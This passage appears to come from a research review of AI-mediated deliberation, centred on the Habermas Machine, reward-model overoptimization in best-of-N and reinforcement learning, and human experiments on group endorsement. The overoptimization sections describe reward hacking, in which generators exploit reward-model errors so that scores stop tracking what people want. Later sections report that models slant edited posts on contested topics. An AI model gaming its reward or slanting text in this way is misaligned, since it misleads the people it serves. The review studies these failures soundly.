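Suppose a group of five would like all 16 drafts equally, and each prediction has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one point. The error in the group's mean then has a standard deviation of about 0.45 points. The highest of the 16 means is typically 1.77 standard deviations too high, or about 0.8 points, so one draft looks better than the rest even though the group would like them all equally.

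| Drafts | KL divergence (nats) | Overestimate, independent errors | Overestimate, same error for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.79 | 1.77 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.12 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 1.45 | 3.24 |

The last column is more worrying because a single network scores everyone. If it overrates a style of writing, it probably does so for all five people, and averaging can't cancel the error. If each person's prediction error has variance 1 and any two errors have correlation $\rho$, the average of $n$ predictions has error variance $\rho+(1-\rho)/n$. At a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.77 for five people and never falls below 0.71, however large the group.

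Turning the scores into rankings doesn't solve this either. It limits the effect of one wildly wrong prediction to one person's vote. But an error that raises a statement's score for everyone also raises it in everyone's ranking.

When errors are independent, an egalitarian objective selects even more on noise, because the lowest of five predictions is noisier than their mean. Choosing the best of 16 equally good drafts then raises the predicted minimum by 1.1 points over a typical draft's. This is easy to miss because a typical draft's predicted minimum is too low by about the same amount, so the two errors nearly cancel and the winner's predicted minimum is nearly accurate on average.

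Real drafts do differ, so selection also picks up some quality. Let $\sigma_q$ be the standard deviation of true quality, $\sigma_e$ that of the error in the group score, and $m_N$ the expected maximum of $N$ standard normal draws. If quality and errors are both normal and independent of each other, then

$$\text{true gain}=\frac{m_N\,\sigma_q^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}},\qquad \text{overestimate}=\frac{m_N\,\sigma_e^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}}$$

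If true quality varies by half a point, best-of-16 selection with perfect predictions would gain 0.88 points. If the predictions for five people have independent errors, it would gain 0.66 points and overestimate the winner's quality by 0.53. If all five predictions share the same error, it would gain only 0.39 points and overestimate the winner's quality by 1.58.

Both quantities grow in proportion to $m_N$, so under these assumptions adding more drafts never lowers true endorsement. More drafts can lower it only if the predictions are especially inaccurate for the highest-scoring statements.

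### When true endorsement starts to fall

Such a fall is characteristic of overoptimization, which Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes as optimization that "causes the true objective to get better, then get worse". Unlike an overfitted model, an overoptimized generator earns higher scores even on new questions, but those scores no longer track what people want.

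Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, explain why the predictions fail for the highest-scoring texts. Early in optimization, high scores correlate with real quality. Strong optimization then pushes the generator towards kinds of text that were rare in the reward model's training data, where the score can depend mostly on features that merely accompanied quality in that data. A reward model trained mostly on ordinary group statements therefore has little basis for scoring a very unusual one.

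Gao, Schulman and Hilton charted the pattern in 2022. Collecting human judgments at every level of optimization would have been expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its judgments and optimized against those. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gold score under best-of-N followed a simple curve:

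$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)$$

The score rises until $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and then falls. The constants depend on the reward model, so the safe number of drafts depends on the system. Going from 16 drafts to 100 takes about six times as much writing but raises $d$ only from 1.35 to 1.90.

### Retraining and other remedies

A developer can collect new ratings of the optimized text and retrain the reward model on them. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, simulated four rounds of this. They used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human raters to compare pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions per round. The generator had 410 million parameters, and the reward models it was trained against had 70 or 160 million.

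In the first round, the gold score fell below zero when reinforcement learning moved the generator more than about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at that distance. Training the reward model on data from all rounds worked better than using only the latest data or a sample. Restarting the generator from its original state each round was most reliable, because an overoptimized generator was hard to repair. For most methods, the gains shrank after three rounds, and a little overoptimization remained under every design.

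Best-of-N would need about $10^{87}$ drafts to reach a divergence of 200 nats. Lambert points out that reinforcement learning typically moves a generator much further than best-of-N does. Divergence doesn't measure harm directly, but the gap is so large that the collapse in the simulation is weak evidence about a system that picks one of 16 drafts.

Bakker and colleagues retrained their reward model once, on the pooled data from both rounds, which was also the best option in the simulation. They stopped because accuracy rose only slightly. But that accuracy is averaged over many kinds of pairs, while selection depends on the predictions for the few highest-scoring drafts. Retraining could have improved those predictions without changing the average much.

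Wang and colleagues are less optimistic about repeated retraining, arguing that a generator and a reward model that adapt to each other may settle on shared blind spots instead of removing them. The simulation could not test this for the raters' own blind spots, because it treated the simulated rater's judgment as the truth.

The most common remedy during fine-tuning is a penalty on distance from the original generator. For group statements, the training objective would be

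$$\mathbb{E}\left[W(y)\right]-\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

where $W(y)$ is the predicted welfare of statement $y$ and a larger $\lambda$ keeps the output closer to what the generator would have written anyway. In best-of-N, the number of drafts has a similar role.

Another option is to combine several reward models. Wolf and colleagues tried combining models from successive rounds, either by averaging their scores or by taking the lowest. Neither method did much better than the latest model alone when the reward models were small, but both improved substantially with larger ones. Taking the lowest score across models guards against a wrong prediction about one person. Egalitarian welfare instead takes the lowest score across people, which can make it more sensitive to wrong predictions, as the arithmetic above shows.

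### Searching word by word

Blair and Larson score a text by its probability under a language model prompted with each person's opinion. They treat writing as a series of choices of the next *token*, a word or part of a word. If $s_{t-1}$ is the text so far and $a_t$ the next token, person $i$'s model gives that token a probability $\pi_i(s_{t-1},a_t)$. The person's score for a complete statement $X$ adds up the logarithms:

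$$U_i(X)=\beta\sum_t\log\pi_i(s_{t-1},a_t)$$

Here $\beta$ is a scaling factor. The system looks for the statement that maximizes the lowest score across the group. Because every token has its own score, an objectionable word counts against the text as soon as it appears. Blair and Larson checked that a change in the prompt affects the right words. When the prompt mentioned that it was morning, replacing "spaghetti" with "pancakes" in a sentence about a meal changed the relative probabilities most at that word.

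They tried two kinds of search. *Finite lookahead* examines every continuation up to a few tokens long, adds the first token of the best one, and repeats. A search that considered only the next token might keep choosing vague words, because these offend nobody immediately. Looking further ahead can show that a contentious opening becomes acceptable once it is qualified. *Beam search* extends several partial texts at each step and keeps only the best of the results. In both cases a language model then tidies up the result, so the final statement isn't exactly the text the search scored.

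### A fair lottery over statements

If the group accepts a random choice, Blair and Larson can offer a stronger guarantee. A lottery $p$ over complete statements is in the *ex-ante core* if no coalition can gain by taking its proportional share of the probability and spending it as it likes. Formally, there must be no coalition $S$ and lottery $p'$ with

$$\frac{|S|}{n}\,U_i(p')\ge U_i(p)\quad\text{for every } i\in S$$

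and a strict inequality for at least one member. Here $U_i(p)$ is person $i$'s expected utility, and the utility of a statement is its probability under that person's model instead of the logarithm.

Suppose three people value statement A at 1 and statement C at 0, and two people value them the other way round. Always choosing A gives the minority nothing. They would object, because putting their two-fifths of the probability on C would give them 0.4. A lottery that chooses A with probability $p$ and C otherwise has Nash welfare $p^3(1-p)^2$, which is highest at $p=3/5$. The minority then gets exactly 0.4 and has no objection. If there is also a compromise that everyone values at 0.7, the lottery with the highest Nash welfare always chooses it.

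The link between Nash welfare and the core follows from one inequality. If $p^*$ maximizes the product of utilities, moving a little probability towards any other lottery $p'$ can't increase the sum of their logarithms, and therefore

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{U_i(p')}{U_i(p^*)}\le n$$

If a coalition $S$ had a valid objection, each of its members would have a ratio of at least $n/|S|$, and at least one would have a higher ratio. Their ratios alone would then add up to more than $n$, which is impossible.

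Blair and Larson prove that a generator can draw from this lottery one token at a time, choosing each token with a probability equal to the share of the remaining lottery that continues with that token. However, the calculation needs a list of all possible statements. Their demonstration used only 81 "statements", built from three options at each of four steps, and random numbers in place of people's opinions. As the simulated preferences became more polarized, coalitions gained more by rejecting the utilitarian choice, but they never gained by rejecting the Nash lottery.

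With three options at each of 100 steps, there would be about $5\times10^{47}$ possible statements. Grouping tokens into larger blocks reduces this number, but it may remove the statements that everyone likes. Blair and Larson prove that the resulting loss of Nash welfare has no upper limit.

The utilities are also a questionable measure of endorsement. A text's probability shrinks with every token, so one slightly unusual phrase can cut a statement's utility to a hundredth for someone who would barely notice the phrase. The guarantee is exact, but it applies to these probabilities, not to people's satisfaction.

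### Better scores that did not carry over

In their main experiment, Blair and Larson generated single statements on three questions from the Habermas Machine data. They measured each statement's *perplexity* under the least satisfied person's model. A perplexity of 3 means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens. Lower is better, because it means the statement is more probable under that person's model. Beam search averaged 2.87, lookahead 4.18 and best-of-4 6.35. A version of the Habermas Machine built by prompting the same model averaged 9.67, and the original system's statements averaged 15.69.

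A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, wrote the statements, guided the search and produced the final scores. Beam search therefore optimized the measure used to evaluate it, while the original Habermas Machine optimized something else.

In a further, more informative experiment, Gemma 2 9B, another small model, wrote the statements and guided the search on five questions. Llama then scored the statements separately, and GPT-4.1, a larger OpenAI model, ranked the six methods' statements on behalf of each participant. Lower is better in every column.

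| Method | Perplexity, Gemma | Perplexity, Llama | Worst rank from any participant, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-50 | 7.43 | 7.58 | 3.33 |
| Beam search | 7.84 | 10.16 | 5.07 |
| Finite lookahead | 8.01 | 8.49 | 5.80 |
| Best-of-10 | 9.03 | 7.67 | 4.33 |
| Best-of-5 | 9.75 | 7.67 | 5.33 |
| Prompted Habermas Machine | 17.11 | 12.48 | 5.40 |

Beam search came second on Gemma's measure, which it was optimizing, and fifth on Llama's. Some of its advantage evidently came from text that scored well under Gemma in particular. Best-of-N's gains carried over to Llama better, but mostly for the first five drafts. Going from one draft to five cut the perplexity by 48 percent under Gemma and 36 percent under Llama. Going from five to 20 cut it by another 29 percent under Gemma but only 5 percent under Llama, and 50 drafts did no better than 20 under either. Results varied widely between questions,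 so these percentages are rough.

More search doesn't always improve even the predicted score. Widening the beam from four partial texts to eight raised Gemma's own perplexity from 7.84 to 12.56. Blair and Larson think this is probably because beam search discards partial texts too early, based on scores for unfinished sentences. This is a failure to optimize rather than overoptimization, and a better reward model wouldn't necessarily fix it.

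No people rated these statements, so the experiment shows only that the models' predictions differ on which statements are best. Llama and GPT-4.1 may also share faults with Gemma, in which case the real gains would be smaller than all three models predict.

### The experiment nobody seems to have run

No published study appears to track how actual endorsement of group statements changes as a system optimizes harder against predicted endorsement. Bakker and colleagues compared two settings, one draft and the best of 16. People preferred the statement chosen from 16, but four drafts might have done as well, and 100 might have done better or worse.

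A direct test wouldn't need an unusually large study, because participants in the original training sessions already rated six statements per question. A group could instead rate the top-ranked statement from sets of 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 drafts by the same generator, without knowing which set each statement came from. Researchers could then see where the real ratings stop rising with the predicted ones. They would also need to plot the ratings of people with minority views separately, because the average could keep rising after those people's endorsement starts to fall.

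## What people endorsed in the human experiments

DeepMind's researchers have run two large studies in which people rated statements that a system had selected for their group. The studies show whether people liked those statements, but they can't settle how far a system should search.

### Statements compared with people's own opinions

Bakker and colleagues first compared their full system with simpler ones. In groups of five, 530 people discussed questions on topics the models had seen in training, and another 267, in groups of four, discussed new topics. Participants wrote their opinions, then rated two statements from each of four systems. In more than 70 percent of comparisons, excluding ties, groups gave the full system a higher average rating than versions of Chinchilla that were only prompted. The full system also did better when the researchers compared only the lowest rating in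 each group.

In rounds that began with group members on both sides of a one-sentence position, 65.6 percent of the system's statements divided the group less than the position had. This is an easy test to pass, since a blunt claim about speed limits will usually divide people more than a paragraph with qualifications. By a stricter measure, 40.8 percent of these rounds ended with a statement that everyone in the group at least somewhat agreed with.

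A second evaluation compared the system with human writing. In groups of four, 375 people each rated three of the system's statements and the opinions of the other three members. On familiar topics, people gave the statements a higher average rating than the opinions 78 percent of the time. They preferred their favorite statement to their favorite opinion 65 percent of the time on these topics and 59.5 percent of the time on new ones.

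Each person's favorite could differ, so this doesn't show that a group would choose one statement over its members' best opinion. The comparison also favors the system, because the people who wrote the opinions were explaining their own views rather than trying to win over the group.

The test with omitted opinions suggests that the system's statements reflected the particular opinions behind them and were not just agreeable text that would suit almost any group. People whose opinions were left out agreed with the statements 0.47 points less than the others did on the seven-point scale (95 percent confidence interval 0.21 to 0.73), but rated their quality only 0.10 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. However, the full system also received more top marks for quality than the simpler ones, and Bakker and colleagues acknowledge that good writing may account for part of its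 lead.

### The Habermas Machine's procedure

The experiments on the Habermas Machine added criticism and revision. For each question, the members of a group of about five wrote opinions, ranked the machine's statements and criticized the winner. They then ranked the revised statements and chose between the original winner and the revised one. They wrote their opinions and criticisms in private. They also rated their agreement with each statement and the quality of its argument.

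Each question took about 15 minutes, and each session covered three questions. The members never talked to one another. They rated their positions on all three questions at the start and end of the session, which let the researchers measure how their opinions changed.

Of the 5,734 participants, 2,473 supplied training data. Each result below comes from a smaller group of between 155 and 1,692 people. Tessler and colleagues registered their sample sizes and main analyses in advance, which limited their freedom to choose analyses that suited the results.

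### Human mediators

To compare the machine with people, the researchers recruited 75 groups of six and made one member of each group the mediator. These ordinary participants, not professionals, received training and could earn up to roughly 50% more by writing statements that the group preferred. In each round, the other members saw one statement from the mediator and one from the machine.

Members preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56 percent of the time. A statistical model that allowed for differences between people and questions estimated the machine's share at 57.5 percent, with a confidence interval from 53.5 to 61.4. The odds of a higher agreement rating were 36 percent greater for the machine's statements, and the preference remained after the researchers adjusted for length.

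The machine did only slightly better than motivated amateurs. It also took seconds, while the mediators took several minutes, and Tessler and colleagues consider this more important than the margin. Neither side could revise its statement after criticism, so the experiment didn't test how a person would have done with the feedback that the machine receives in its full procedure. A professional mediator would probably also have done better than the amateurs.

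The abstract says that participants rated the AI statements as more "informative, clear, and unbiased". The detailed results are more limited. A panel of 155 people who had not taken part in the discussions judged the AI statements clearer, more informative and less likely to express the writer's own opinion. But the panel's ratings of whether the statements summarized the group's opinions fairly did not differ significantly.

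### What criticism added

Three further sets of participants, 1,692 people in all, tried the full procedure. They preferred the revised winner to the first one in 68, 64 and 66 percent of choices.

People might prefer a revised statement because they have put work into it or because they saw it last. To check whether the content of their criticisms also mattered, the researchers ran another experiment in which 245 people all wrote criticisms. They then rated machine-written statements, some generated using the criticisms and others without them. People ranked the statements that used the criticisms higher, and the difference was still significant after adjusting for length (p = 0.004). The content therefore mattered, although effort and timing may still account for some of the original preference.

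### Whether people changed their minds

Agreeing with a statement is different from changing one's position on the underlying question. To measure changes in position, Tessler and colleagues calculated the gap between the percentage of a group that agreed with a position, such as "Taxes are too high", and the percentage that disagreed. A group split three to two scores 20, a group split four to one scores 60, and a unanimous group scores 100.

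This measure rose by 8.6, 9.3 and 5.9 points in the three sets of participants. If one person in a group of five switches from the minority to the majority, the measure rises by 40 points, so an average rise of eight points is equivalent to one such switch in every five discussions. In the first set, the share of groups in which everyone was on the same side rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent. People moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

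Participants' own accounts also suggest that they usually kept their views. They reported no change in 60.3 percent of rounds and said they had moved closer to the group in 30.1 percent. Yet in two-thirds of rounds they chose the final group statement over their original opinion as the best expression of their current view. Evidently, many people thought the group's text put their existing view better than they had, or added something they were happy to accept.

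A control experiment tested whether learning what others think was enough to produce the same convergence. In it, 372 people read and rated one another's opinions instead of group statements. Their agreement score did not change significantly (it fell by 0.5 points, p = 0.64), and the difference from the groups that used the machine was statistically significant.

This control has two limitations. The people in it exchanged no replies, so it doesn't show what an ordinary conversation would have done. They also wrote no criticisms, so the two procedures differed in more than the presence of a mediator. The experiment with human mediators helps with the second limitation, because it had no criticisms either. An exploratory analysis of the rounds in which the human's statement won showed similar convergence. This suggests that a good statement of common ground can bring people closer together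 whether a person or a machine writes it.

### A virtual citizens' assembly

Most participants came from an online recruitment platform. For a more representative test, the researchers worked with the Sortition Foundation, a nonprofit that selects members for citizens' assemblies. It recruited 200 people who matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. They met online for an hour a week over three weeks in April and May 2023. Endorsement of the statements was about as high as in the earlier experiments, and agreement within groups rose in the same way.

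Every group discussed the same nine questions, so the researchers could check whether separate groups moved in the same direction. They found some evidence of this on five questions:

| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after | Evidence for a shift in ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% | p < 0.001 |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% | p < 0.001 |
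| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% | p < 0.05 |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% | p < 0.05 |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% | p < 0.05 |

Views on Brexit did not change. Opposition to free childcare from birth rose from 33 to 41 percent, but the change in ratings was not significant.

The first two shifts are unlikely to be due to chance. The other three are less certain, because the researchers tested nine questions and this part of the analysis was exploratory. The cause is also unclear, since no comparison group considered the same questions without the machine. People may have changed their positions because they spent 15 minutes thinking about prisons, because they read good arguments from others, or because the machine's wording favored one side. Tessler and colleagues tested the last possibility and found no significant link between how often the statements leaned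 towards a position and how many people moved to it (p = 0.15). That makes a large effect from the wording less likely but doesn't rule out a small one.

### What these experiments could not test

The assembly left out the stage in which members of a real assembly learn the facts and question experts. The machine doesn't check facts, so if a group starts with a false belief, the statement may repeat it and still win high endorsement. The researchers also screened the questions to avoid provoking offensive comments, so the results may not apply to the most heated disputes.

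All the participants lived in the UK, and no group had more than five people writing opinions. Tessler and colleagues see no reason why the results should be specific to the UK. They also expect the method to work for hundreds of people, because newer models can read far more text at once. But a larger group is also harder to represent in one statement. The machine's statements in the mediator experiment averaged 126 words. Every member of a group of five can expect to recognize something of their own in a paragraph that long, but most members of a group of 500 can't.

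The researchers measured opinions right after each session and report no later follow-up. Some of the convergence may have faded within days, and some participants may have given the answers they thought the exercise called for.

The statements also had no real consequences. People who know that a text will become policy may read it more suspiciously and refuse a compromise that they would accept in a paid study. Tessler and colleagues add that someone may endorse a statement as the fair outcome of a discussion without fully sharing its view. A high rating could therefore mean that a participant agreed with the statement or that they found it a reasonable account of where the group ended up, and only the first would be much use to a council choosing a speed limit.

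Participants also knew that an algorithm had produced the statements. According to a summary by the research group MINT, *Letter in Science* (2025), the philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg argue in a letter to *Science* that people may have trusted the algorithm because they thought it more objective than it was, without understanding design choices such as the ranking method. An experimenter could test this by showing the same statements to two sets of groups and telling one set that a person had written them.

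### Dividing money between charities

In a later DeepMind experiment, reported in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), groups of three discussed how to divide real donations among charities, with $7,200 at stake across the whole project. The language model joined the group's text chat as a facilitator. It did not predict anyone's endorsement or write a statement for approval, so the experiment tested AI mediation more broadly rather than the Habermas Machine's method.

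In the main study, 675 people in 225 groups each completed three rounds. In every round they divided a budget among three charities on their own, talked for five minutes, and divided it again. One round had no facilitator, one had a facilitator that mostly summarized, and one had a facilitator that stepped in when it detected a problem from a list of common ones, such as agreeing too early. An earlier study with 204 people compared facilitators built on three different models.

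Neither kind of facilitator significantly increased agreement. The estimated effects were positive, and the main study was large enough that it would probably have detected a small effect. But agreement had little room to increase, because the typical group had already reached 91 after its first discussion, on a scale where 100 is complete agreement. The rules encouraged agreement by giving groups that agreed more a greater say over the real donations. The Habermas Machine's groups had no such incentive and often remained divided.

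The facilitators changed where the money went. The Global Fund for Women's share of the budget was 5.5 percentage points lower in rounds with the problem-spotting facilitator than in rounds without a facilitator, and 3.8 points lower with the summarizing facilitator (p < 0.001). Based on reading the conversations, Parisi and colleagues think the facilitators often repeated one participant's proposal for dividing the money, which gave unusual suggestions more weight.

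This finding calls for some caution because the researchers had not planned the analysis and compared nine charities under each of two facilitators. Each charity came up only once per group, so about 75 groups discussed it under each condition. A p-value below 0.001 would remain significant after correcting for the 18 comparisons. But if the test treated the three members of a group as independent, it overstated the certainty, because people who have just talked to each other tend to give similar answers.

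If the effect is real, it reveals a gap in the Habermas Machine experiments, which measured how strongly people endorsed a statement and how much they agreed afterwards. Two statements could score equally on both and still lead a group to different policies, just as two discussions here could end in equal agreement but send money to different charities. Nobody has checked how much the policy content of a group's statement would change if the machine ran again on the same opinions.

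Participants still preferred having a facilitator, and many said it made the discussion more inclusive. The transcripts don't clearly support this. Groups sent an average of 14 messages with either facilitator and 15 without one, and the messages were no more evenly spread among members when there was a facilitator. Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion". That may be too strong, because message counts don't measure whether others took a person's point seriously. But the counts do show that satisfaction with an AI mediator is poor evidence that the mediator gave quieter people a larger part in the discussion.

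### Other tests since 2024

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the Habermas Machine experiments, either outside the UK or with a newer model writing the statements. Tessler and colleagues wrote in 2026 that there has been "relatively little empirical work" on how well language models support deliberation. Habermolt uses newer models and the same voting rule, but Low and colleagues evaluated its statements with AI judges, so their evaluation adds no evidence about what people endorse.

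The closest independent test is *Beyond Moderation*, a working paper on a method called Dynamic Deliberation. Participants discuss a topic in several rounds on an online platform. Between rounds, a language model writes consensus statements for them to vote on and suggests what to discuss next, based on where agreement seems to be growing. Participants preferred the resulting conversations and outcomes, and the effects were strongest among people who began with the most extreme views. This fits the DeepMind results and goes somewhat further, because these participants talked to each other. But the suggested topics may have contributed as much to the effects as the statements did.

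*Generating Place-Based Compromises Between Two Points of View* (2026) tested a simpler selection score, which measures how close a proposed compromise is to each of two opposing views and favors compromises about equally close to both. Participants in a 50-person evaluation clearly preferred compromises from a model that used this score to those from other approaches. The score uses closeness to a view as a proxy for approval by the people who hold it, a much cruder prediction than a personalized reward model makes.

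Other experiments have used language models to improve the discussion itself, with mixed results. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) compared groups that had no facilitator, a written message, a human facilitator or an AI facilitator. Between 77 and 80 percent of members said they would work with the same group again, and the four conditions did not differ significantly. Participants rated human and AI facilitators well for drawing out information and keeping the group on task.

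*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) used a task with a right answer, so groups could be judged on more than their satisfaction. The 414 participants chose between candidates, one of whom was better than the group's members could tell from what each knew at the start. A model that addressed the whole group brought out the most information about the best candidate, but only half of those groups ended with two or three members knowing all of that candidate's outstanding qualities. Members of these groups sent an estimated 19 percent more messages containing specific information than members of groups where a model helped each person individually, but this difference is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 12 percent fewer to 61 percent more.

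The DeepMind experiments would be fairly easy to replicate directly. The Habermas Machine's questions and the ratings used to train and test it are public, although researchers in another country would need to replace the many questions about British politics. Cost shouldn't be a serious obstacle, since the whole study by Bakker and colleagues, with more than 3,200 participants, cost about £46,000.

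## What these rewards favor and what they suppress

The human experiments measured how much people liked the winning statements. Tessler and colleagues also analyzed the texts of those statements to find out whose views they contained.

### The weight of minority opinions

The researchers used a sentence encoder, which turns a text into a list of 768 numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For each question, they encoded one sentence that agreed with the position, such as "Yes, I agree. We should raise taxes", and one that disagreed. The line between the two encoded sentences is an agree-disagree axis, and every opinion and group statement is scored by where it falls along that axis.

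The researchers then modeled each group statement's score as a mixture of the scores of the opinions behind it. With one average score for each side, the model is

$$z=(1-w)\,z_{\text{majority}}+w\,z_{\text{minority}}$$

where $z$ is the group statement's score and $w$ is the minority's weight. If the majority's opinions average 1 and the minority's average −1, a statement at 0.42 gives the minority a weight of 0.29.

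Minorities made up 29 percent of a group on average, and the first statements gave them a weight of 0.29, in proportion to their size. After criticism that weight rose to 0.36, with a standard error of 0.03. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the first statement appeals to the majority, the minority objects, and the revision moves towards the minority.

A statement can score the same on this axis whether it includes the minority's points or merely softens the majority's. In the example above, a statement that takes no side would score about 0, which counts as a minority weight of 0.5 even if it contains nothing the minority wrote. The rise in minority weight from 0.29 to 0.36 corresponds to a drop in score from 0.42 to 0.28, which could come from more hedging as easily as from more minority content.

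A single axis also leaves out people's reasons. Someone who wants lower speed limits because they ride horses on country lanes scores much the same as someone worried about pollution, so a statement that discusses only pollution would seem to represent both. The axis is also a rough measure of position, since the scores given to people's opinions explained only 41 percent of the variation in how they rated their own positions. Tessler and colleagues (2026) call the measure "imperfect" because common ground often involves new ideas and framings that go beyond mixing the original opinions.

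An average weight also guarantees nothing about any particular group. Minorities would average 0.29 if half of them had a weight of 0.58 and the other half had none, which is why Chooi and colleagues want a rule that protects minorities every time. Tessler and colleagues report that 96 percent of group statements scored within the range of their group's opinions, but a statement that only repeated the majority's view would also fall within that range.

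A panel of outside raters provided a check that doesn't depend on the encoder. The raters found no significant difference between the machine's statements and the human mediators' in fairness or in whether they included the minority view, but they thought the machine captured the majority's view better (p = 0.037). These statements came from the experiment without criticism, so the panel didn't judge the revised ones, which gave the minority more weight.

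### Movement towards the majority

People's own positions moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority. About 77 percent of rounds began with some disagreement. The majority grew in 29 to 32 percent of rounds, depending on the set of participants, and the minority grew in 20 to 26 percent.

These figures understate how much more likely minority members were to switch sides, because majorities had more people who could switch. If each change was one person switching and minorities made up 29 percent of each group, a minority member was roughly three times as likely to switch as a majority member. This estimate is rough because some people began as neutral and several could move at once.

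Tessler and colleagues checked whether people had moved towards the majority simply because they saw many statements that leaned that way. Groups that saw more of these statements did not move significantly further (p = 0.37), so the researchers concluded that the content of the statements mattered, not mere exposure. But comparing groups can't detect an influence that all of them shared. For example, every statement used "we" for the group, so a minority member could usually infer what most of the others thought.

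Movement towards the majority can be reasonable, since three people can offer more arguments than two and may be right. But people in the control experiment read one another's opinions without converging, so the majority's arguments alone probably don't explain the movement. Something about putting those arguments into a shared statement seems to have added to their effect.

### Length and polish

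In the experiment with human mediators, the machine's statements were on average about 20 words longer than theirs. Longer statements ranked higher and received higher ratings for agreement and quality. The machine's statements still scored higher on agreement after adjustment for length.

That adjustment doesn't remove any preference for length from the reward model. The model was trained on rankings in which longer statements did better, so it may predict that people will prefer a longer draft whatever it proposes. Picking the highest-scoring of 16 drafts would then favor longer ones.

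Besides learning from the rankings, the reward model learned to predict whether a participant had rated a statement's quality high or low. Because the same network does both, its predictions of agreement may depend partly on how well a draft is written. It could then score a fluent draft that ignores the minority above a clumsy one that includes it.

People seem able to separate agreement from quality. When Bakker and colleagues left some people's opinions out of a statement, those people agreed with it about half a point less than the others did but rated its quality nearly as high. This shows that content affects agreement, but not how much good writing adds to it. Researchers could measure that by having people rate their agreement with polished and plain versions of the same proposals. If polish added half a point, it could be enough to hide the omission of someone's opinion.

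### Statements that say little

Tessler and colleagues (2026) predict that maximizing endorsement in large groups might produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance", though they note that the machine's statements to small groups were informative. A preference for longer text might keep the statements from being short, but they could still be bland.

The strength of the pressure towards blandness depends on how the system combines people's scores. Suppose 5 percent of the public would reject a proposal. A random group of five has a 77 percent chance of containing nobody who rejects it, but a group of 100 has only a 0.6 percent chance. A system that maximizes the lowest score would therefore drop almost every specific proposal as the group grew. If the system maximizes the mean instead, the share of people expected to reject the proposal stays at 5 percent whatever the group's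 size. Large groups could still get bland statements under the mean if their members care about different things, because a detail that matters to a few people adds little to the average.

Low and colleagues want Habermolt's statements to be "a shared position the group can act on", but the AI judges in their comparison rated the winning statements closer to general principles than to policies. Agents spoke for people in those debates, and a recent experiment suggests that such agents may themselves make a group's language more abstract.

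Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, had groups of 24 players describe an abstract shape made of geometric pieces. In each of 40 rounds, the players were paired at random, described the shape separately, then saw their partner's description and a score for how similar the two were. The researchers varied the share of AI agents in the groups. Groups converged slightly more with 12.5 percent agents than with none, much less with a third or a half, and strongly again with 75 percent.

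The two mixed groups that converged well settled on very different descriptions:

| Feature of the final descriptions | 12.5% AI agents | 75% AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Concreteness of the words (1–5) | 2.99 | 2.72 |
| Comparison with a real object or creature (0–1) | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Description of the shape as a whole (0–1) | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Description of an action (0–1) | 0.39 | 0.00 |

Groups with few AI agents used words like "rabbit" and "sit", while groups with many used words like "triangle" and "asymmetrical". The human players also agreed less with the final description when most of the group was AI, so convergence on shared wording did not show that people endorsed it.

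Little of this carries over to the Habermas Machine. The agents were players, not mediators, and the game rewarded similar descriptions instead of approval. At 75 percent, agents also wrote most of the descriptions, so the change partly reflects how this model describes shapes. "Triangle" is abstract in that it doesn't compare the shape to a real object, but it isn't vague like a policy without details. Chen and colleagues also advise caution about applying the results to richer settings. The experiment is more relevant to Habermolt, where agents write both the opinions and the candidates, and similar agents could pull a group towards their own wording without anyone intending it.

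### Slant from the model

A language model may also favor one side of an issue. In the virtual citizens' assembly, Tessler and colleagues found no significant link between how often the machine's statements leaned towards a position and how many people moved to it. The estimated effect was 0.11 with a standard error of 0.07, so the data are compatible with both no effect and an effect about twice the estimate.

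The check tests whether a lean in the statements predicted changes of opinion, not whether the statements leaned. It also relies on the agree-disagree axis, so it would miss a statement that takes a middle position but gives one side's reasons more space.

In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) measured slant more directly. They asked nine language models from five families to write or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics, with instructions to preserve the original voice and meaning. Classifiers scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favor). All the models introduced slants. Google's Gemma 3 12B, for example, made the posts it improved more favorable on every topic except atheism.

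Some of this may come from a generally positive tone. The topics included Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, and a model that makes posts friendlier to both isn't simply taking a political side. But when the researchers added an ideological viewpoint to the instructions, the slants shifted in the expected direction, so their measure does respond to political content.

The researchers then modeled a social network in which everyone sees other people's posts after an AI has edited them. Let $\lambda$ be the weight people give to their original opinion and $m$ the share of an opinion that survives editing. The rest moves towards a fixed position that the AI treats as neutral. If everyone is equally stubborn and influence is balanced across the network, the final shift in average opinion is

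$$\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda+(1-\lambda)(1-m)}$$

times the slant from editing everyone's original opinion once. With $\lambda=0.2$ and $m=0.9$ the shift is 2.9 times as large, because people respond to posts that are already slanted and the AI then slants their responses. In simulations on part of Twitter's real network, with slants estimated from Gemma's edits, the shift was up to 8.9 times as large.

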